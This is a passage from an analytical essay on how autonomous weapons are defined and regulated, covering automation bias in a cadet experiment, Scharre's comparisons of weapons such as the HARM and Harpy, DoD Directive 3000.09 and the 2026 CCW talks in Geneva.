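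Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. If those rates applied to a targeting program, cadets would follow about 8 of every 100 wrong recommendations and the public about 18.

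Cadets were recorded as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but both figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516 trials, so they seem to have included those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

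The result on wrong advice is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish whether military training caused the difference. The two surveys took place three years apart, many people gained experience with AI in between, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The experiment also didn't test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning.

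Supervisors of real weapons may be less alert than the cadets, because about half the advice in the experiment was wrong, while a good targeting program might be wrong only 1% of the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose one program is wrong in 10% of cases and its crew catches 90% of the errors, so 10 errors in every 1,000 cases get through. If a better program is wrong in 1% of cases but its crew catches only half the errors, 5 get through. The better program is still safer, but by a factor of two rather than ten.

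### Does experience make a machine predictable?

Scharre suggests that whether people call a machine automated or autonomous depends mostly on how well they understand it. An unfamiliar machine seems autonomous because its user doesn't yet understand well how it works. As the user gains experience, the same machine starts to seem merely automated.

This describes his thermostat well, since he needed only one hot house to learn about the "away" setting. Surprises are a poor way to learn about a weapon, because each one could kill someone. Crews can gain some experience safely in exercises, or by running the program with the weapons disabled, as Aegis crews do. The ICRC notes that users often can't find out how a machine-learning system reaches its output, and with a large network the engineers may not be able to either. After years of use, a crew can know what such a system usually does without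 knowing why.

Experience can also go out of date. Suppose a drone's recogniser fails in 2% of missions, and nine in ten of these failures happen at dusk. A crew that learns this and stops flying at dusk will have failures in only about 0.2% of its missions. The manufacturer then retrains the recogniser, which fixes the dusk problem and halves the overall failure rate to 1%, but the remaining failures follow a pattern nobody has noticed yet. Although the new version is better on average, this crew now has about five times as many failures as before. It could reduce its failures again by learning the new pattern, but another update might change that pattern too.

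A program that keeps learning after launch is even harder to predict, because it may no longer behave like the version people tested. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that such changes could make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Developers can prevent changes during a mission by freezing the program before launch and retraining it only between missions, but they must then test each new version.

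Most weapons don't yet raise this problem. The robotics researcher Cummings (2026) writes that the vast majority of AI in weapons is still rule-based, but that significant efforts are under way to add neural networks and AI agents. A summary of the same paper, GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), warns that generative and agentic AI can be non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. It calls them highly unsuitable for weapons, but recommends strict testing and governance of AI weapons instead of outright bans.

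Randomness alone doesn't prevent useful predictions. Nobody can predict one roll of a fair die, but about 1,000 of 6,000 rolls will be sixes. Frequent changes to the program are a bigger obstacle, because results from an old version may not apply to the new one. If an army accepted an update every month and had to restart testing for each version, it would need about 100 trials a day, all without a failure, to show that each version's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000.

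## Should a weapon count as autonomous by its program or by its freedom to act?

If a manufacturer can replace a drone's program every month, a law that covers only certain kinds of program might apply to the drone one month but not the next. A law could instead depend on how long the drone may search, how large an area it may cover and what targets it may look for, whichever software it runs. Scharre defines autonomous weapons by this freedom to act: "It is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon."

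The definition of autonomy affects which weapons any new rules would cover. If autonomy requires a program that learns or reasons, the rules would exclude many weapons that already choose their own targets. If it requires only the freedom to choose a target, the rules would also cover simple weapons from the 1980s.

### Two weapons that hunt radars

Scharre's main example compares the HARM (High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile) and the Harpy, which both look for and attack enemy radars but leave very different decisions to the person who launches them.

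| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the air | About 4.5 minutes | Over 2.5 hours |
| Distance | Over 90 km | Up to 500 km |
| What the person chooses | A particular radar | An area and a period in which to destroy any enemy radar |
| Scharre's category | Semiautonomous | Fully autonomous |

The HARM flies at more than 1,200 km/h and can't loiter, so it is useful only against a radar that somebody has already located. The Harpy's user doesn't need to know of any particular radar. They decide to destroy whatever enemy radars are in the area, and the munition picks one.

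A rough calculation shows why the extra time matters. If unexpected radars switch on at random within a weapon's reach, twice an hour on average, the chance that at least one does so during a flight of *t* hours is

1 − e^(−2*t*).

This comes to 14% for the HARM's flight and over 99% for the Harpy's. The Harpy's user must therefore expect it to meet radars that nobody knew about at launch, and one of these could belong to a friendly unit or stand next to a hospital. A better recogniser might reject the friendly radar, but it wouldn't change who made the choice.

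A more sophisticated weapon can be less autonomous. The Harop, a later version of the Harpy, adds a radio link through which an operator, rather than the munition, can choose the target. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile had much older electronics than either, yet Scharre considers it the first operational fully autonomous weapon because it searched a wide area for ships by itself.

In practice, intelligence and freedom still influence each other. Scharre notes that simple recognition software has limited the use of fully autonomous weapons, since armed forces may not trust a crude weapon with much freedom. Officers were reluctant to fire the Tomahawk because of its cost, but cost matters less for a drone that can return to base with its weapons unused. An air force could send the drone out to search on evidence too thin to justify using up a missile.

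The comparison works well because the two weapons differ so much, but many weapons fall between them. At the same invented rate, a half-hour flight would give a 63% chance of meeting an unexpected radar, and there is no particular minute of flight at which a homing missile becomes an autonomous weapon. Scharre distinguishes the two by whether the person knew the specific target at launch. Time and distance are evidence of that, since a weapon that can fly for only a few minutes is of little use to someone who doesn't know where the target is.

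### A mine that launches a torpedo

Mines are hard to classify by this test because they can't search but may stay live for years. An ordinary mine explodes where it lies, but the American Mk 60 CAPTOR, a naval mine in service through the 1980s and 1990s, released a torpedo that homed on its target from up to 8,000 yards (7.3 km) away. According to Scharre, the only mine of this type still in service when he wrote was the PMK-2, which Russia and China used.

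The CAPTOR's 7.3 km radius covers about 168 square kilometres. An ordinary mine that reacts to ships within 50 metres covers less than a hundredth of a square kilometre, so the CAPTOR's area is more than 20,000 times as large. Its program need not be more complex, since a threshold could release the torpedo, which could then follow the sound much like the German torpedoes of 1943. But whoever laid the mine would have to consider every ship that might pass within 7 km, instead of only those that sailed directly over it. Scharre reasonably treats the CAPTOR as closer to a loitering munition than to a traditional mine.

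A single measure of freedom, such as area multiplied by time, can give similar scores to weapons that need different restrictions. An ordinary naval mine that covers 0.008 square kilometres for ten years would score about 700 square-kilometre-hours. A loitering munition that can detect radars within 10 km at any moment and flies for 2.5 hours would score about 785. A timer would remove most of the mine's danger, whereas the loitering munition needs a boundary around its search area. Rules therefore have to limit time and area separately, just as engineers had to stop describing a whole mission by one level of automation.

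### Forty warheads and a few seconds

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American anti-tank bomb, has the opposite combination, with many choices and very little time. An aircraft releases a canister that glides towards the target area and ejects ten smaller munitions on parachutes. Near the ground, each munition fires rockets that make it climb and spin, then flings out four discs the size of ice hockey pucks, which Scharre calls skeets. Each skeet scans the ground with laser and infrared sensors, and if it detects a vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the thin armour on top.

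Nobody approves the individual shots of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's forty skeets, so the weapon would count as autonomous under a definition based only on whether a machine picks the exact object it hits. But each skeet can search for only a few seconds, and all forty together cover a few acres, so the crew must already know that the area contains a group of tanks. Scharre compares the weapon to a salvo of forty homing munitions fired at one tight cluster.

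This argument is persuasive about who chose the column of tanks, but less so about who chose each vehicle in it. If an ambulance has joined the column since the crew last looked, a skeet might attack it, and the short search time would not prevent that. The number of attacks a weapon can make after one decision also matters. A HARM can hit only one wrong object, while forty skeets could hit several. Limits on a weapon's freedom should therefore cover how many times it may strike, as well as how long and how widely it may search.

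### The case for looking at the program

There is also a good case for judging weapons by their programs. An automated weapon carries out rules that its designers wrote and its users chose to activate. Engineers and lawyers can review those rules before anyone uses the weapon. If it fires, it is because a person decided in advance that it should fire in such a case. On this view, existing law on how people use weapons is enough, and new laws should wait for machines whose behaviour nobody has specified.

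A broad definition might also lead some governments to refuse any rules at all, because it would put defensive weapons they depend on in the same category as a drone that hunts people in a city. Scharre counted more than thirty countries with such defensive weapons, which can fire at incoming rockets and missiles under human supervision. Ships and bases have relied on them for decades.

Several governments have taken positions of this kind. British military doctrine in 2011 and 2017 described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". A commander might tell such a system to keep a valley safe for a convoy, and it would work out what that required. The doctrine classed machines that follow predefined rules as automated. China's 2018 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva described weapons that, among other features, nobody could stop once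 they had started, would kill regardless of the target, and could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. A Russian definition offered at the same talks left out ordnance, which on its face would exclude a loitering munition such as the Harpy.

These definitions are so narrow that they would cover few, if any, weapons now in use. The Harpy doesn't understand a commander's intent, and neither does a Russian V2U drone that attacks whatever its recogniser scores highly enough. A manufacturer could keep a weapon outside the Chinese description by adding a way to stop it or by freezing its software before launch. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so banning a weapon that killed regardless of the target would add very little.

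Automated weapons mostly do behave as programmed, but this doesn't show that they are safe. Landmines behave as programmed, and so did the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. In both cases, people knew the rule but not who would trigger it. The more time and space a weapon has to act in, the more possible triggers its user has to foresee, even if its program is very simple.

The program still matters. Two drones might each have an hour to search the same area, one using fixed rules that engineers can check and the other using a learned policy that they can only test by running it. The second may need much more testing, and perhaps a smaller area, before anyone could use it responsibly. Freedom of action is the better test of whether a weapon chooses its own targets, but how much freedom people allow it should depend partly on how well they can predict its program.

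### What does it mean to select a target?

People who accept a test based on freedom still need to say what the weapon is free to do. The usual wording is that an autonomous weapon can "select and engage" targets, but Heather Roff, a political philosopher who studies autonomous weapons, has objected that "select" is unclear.

Suppose an officer sees five enemy warships on a screen and fires a missile at the group. When the missile arrives, its seeker detects all five and steers it towards the largest. The seeker has selected one ship from the group the officer chose. If "select" means choosing the exact object, many ordinary homing missiles count as autonomous weapons. If it means only deciding what kind of thing to attack, hardly any weapon does, because even the Harpy's user selects the target by deciding to attack enemy radars.

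The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, falls between these two readings. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if the weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. By this standard, the officer who fired at the five warships selected the target and the Harpy's user did not. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is semi-autonomous if the crew aims it at a particular column.

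Groups can break up, however. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If they drove at 30 km/h, each could be anywhere within 10 km of its old position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the swarm finds tanks there, it has to decide which belonged to the original formation. Tan says this would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the first attack would be responsible for an unlawful one later.

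Homing missiles that find their target only after launch raise a similar difficulty. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. This makes sense, but it makes the category depend partly on how people use the missile. An anti-ship missile may find only the intended ship if the sighting is recent, but may have to choose among several ships if the sighting is old. An inspector therefore couldn't tell which category the missile's next launch would belong to by examining the missile alone.

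The ICRC's 2021 position defines autonomous weapons more broadly, as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This definition fits the Harpy well, and it also covers mines, which the ICRC has called rudimentary autonomous weapons.

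Because that definition is so broad, the ICRC doesn't propose to ban every weapon it covers. It wants to ban weapons that people can't sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it proposes human supervision and limits on the kinds of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. So a weapon comes under the rules if it is free to choose a target, and the predictability of its program helps decide whether anyone may use it. This deals with the strongest objection to a broad definition, since a ship could keep its missile defences even if they are classed as autonomous.

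### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 also defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do rather than by how its program works. The definition includes systems that an operator can watch and override, and a weapon that runs on fixed rules can meet it as easily as one that runs on a neural network.

The directive excludes several kinds of weapon, including mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, and autonomous systems in cyberspace. Excluding mines fits poorly with a definition based on function, because an armed mine attacks without further intervention. The directive makes no exception for mines that launch torpedoes, so the CAPTOR might be excluded because it is called a mine, even though it has far more reach than many weapons the directive covers.

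The American policy directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Nor does it require a human in the loop for every attack, though people often assume it does. According to Tan, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. A commander who studies an area, decides that only enemy radars are transmitting there and releases a Harpy-like weapon for an hour might satisfy the requirement without approving any individual attack.

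It does limit freedom of action. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. It can request input only if it still has a communications link, so a drone without one would have to stop.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that there are plans for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the armed forces receive the weapon, the same officials review it again, except that the under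 secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. By then the tests must have shown, among other things, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are also exempt, provided that they select equipment and not people as targets. A similar exemption covers the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", when the pressure to use an immature weapon is likely to be greatest.

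The table compares Scharre's assessment of each weapon with how the directive would classify it. The directive's classifications come from applying its text to each weapon, because some of these weapons are foreign or no longer in service.

| Weapon | What a person has chosen | Scharre's assessment | Under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A particular radar | Semiautonomous | Semi-autonomous |
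| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | A group of vehicles at a known place | Like a salvo of homing munitions | Semi-autonomous if the group is specific |
| Harpy | An area and a kind of target | Fully autonomous | Autonomous, with senior review |
| Patriot in automatic mode | A defended area and a kind of threat | Supervised autonomous | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review when it defends people against missiles |
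| CAPTOR | A place on the seabed | More like an autonomous weapon than an ordinary mine | Probably outside, as a mine |
| Landmine | A place on the ground | Automatic, with no freedom to search | Outside |

A weapon's program becomes important again after approval. Officials must review the weapon again if a new version has substantially different algorithms, so that it falls outside what they approved. The same applies to substantial changes in its missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures it will face. This is a sensible way to combine the two tests. A software update wouldn't remove a weapon from the autonomous category, but it could make the old approval invalid. The rule depends heavily on how "substantially" is interpreted. A manufacturer that retrains a recogniser every month might regard each update as minor, although a year of them could produce a very different weapon.

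Tan reads the directive as meaning that the United States doesn't currently authorise the use of offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and notes that no reports suggest otherwise. But the Pentagon hasn't said so directly, and the directive doesn't forbid them. Such a weapon could enter service once the necessary officials had approved it.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 version therefore remains the best public guide to American policy.

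Two proposals for the revision address questions that a definition based on function leaves open. CSIS would include command software by applying the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether the agent is in a munition or in the software that directs it. CSIS points out that NSPM-11 treats AI as several layers of technology and requires people to be able to monitor and correct AI systems. If the directive's reviews covered only drones and missiles, they could miss the program that decides where to send those weapons.

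Tan would keep the existing definitions but have the Pentagon clarify them. It should explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" has to be, using the scattered tanks as a hard case, and how to classify AI agents that draw up plans and propose attacks to a commander. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps.

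The proposals address different problems. CSIS keeps the words "select and engage", so a commander still couldn't tell from its definition whether the swarm may hunt the scattered tanks. Tan raises the question of command software but leaves the answer to the Pentagon. If a program picked a building from a list and sent a missile to its coordinates without anyone checking, it would clearly fall under the CSIS definition, but under the present text a developer could argue that the missile selects nothing and that the program isn't a weapon.

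CSIS goes too far, however, in saying that its proposal covers any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Software that schedules fuel deliveries can lead to a kill, because aircraft need fuel to carry out an attack. A senior review of every such program would take attention away from the few that choose targets. The proposed definition is better than this explanation and, combined with Tan's clarification of target groups, would cover command software that chooses targets on its own but not software that only advises. A person who approves every recommendation without looking would remain a problem for both the definition and the clarification.

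### The definition at the Geneva talks

Governments have discussed the same questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

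The group met formally for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. A 2025 version described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. Like the Pentagon's definition, this one depends on what the system does. It doesn't require the system to learn or understand intent. The word "combination" might also cover a drone and the separate software that chooses its targets, which is close to what CSIS recommends. Delegations were still debating the draft in March 2026, Varella reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

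They adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch described it to a preparatory meeting later that month, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report characterised the weapons, confirmed that the law of war applies to them and called for human control and judgement. Its measures to reduce risk were based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. That requirement concerns the program and its surroundings, so the agreed elements, like the ICRC's proposals, don't rely on the definition alone.

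Austria told the meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, before the experts agreed on the report, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The 2025 wording may therefore differ from what the experts finally accepted. Austria wanted the report to become the basis for treaty negotiations and argued that another mandate for discussion wouldn't solve the remaining disputes. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans. It said human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes, and it argued that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

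Under Russia's approach, governments could agree on a definition and still keep very different practices. One might require an operator to approve every target, while another might consider writing the targeting rules to be enough control. Both would say a human was in control, and an outside observer could not easily show that either was breaking the rule.

The members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. The talks ran past their deadline on the last scheduled day, and *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

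On Saturday they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not authorise it to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reported that the members will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Løvold attributes the final wording to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also emphasised Russia's role. Jurist named the United States as well, because it preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.

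Many other governments, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" because consensus had ruled out anything stronger.

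The Swiss assessment has some merit. The experts can write the same definition and limits whether their task is to "elaborate" or to "negotiate", and Russia or the United States could have blocked the final text under either word. But a mandate to negotiate a treaty would have required governments to aim for binding rules, a commitment they can now postpone until the drafting is over. Supporters of binding rules could also leave the consensus forum and write a treaty elsewhere, as Canada and others did with the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could use a strict definition, but it would bind only the states that joined, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined the Ottawa Treaty.
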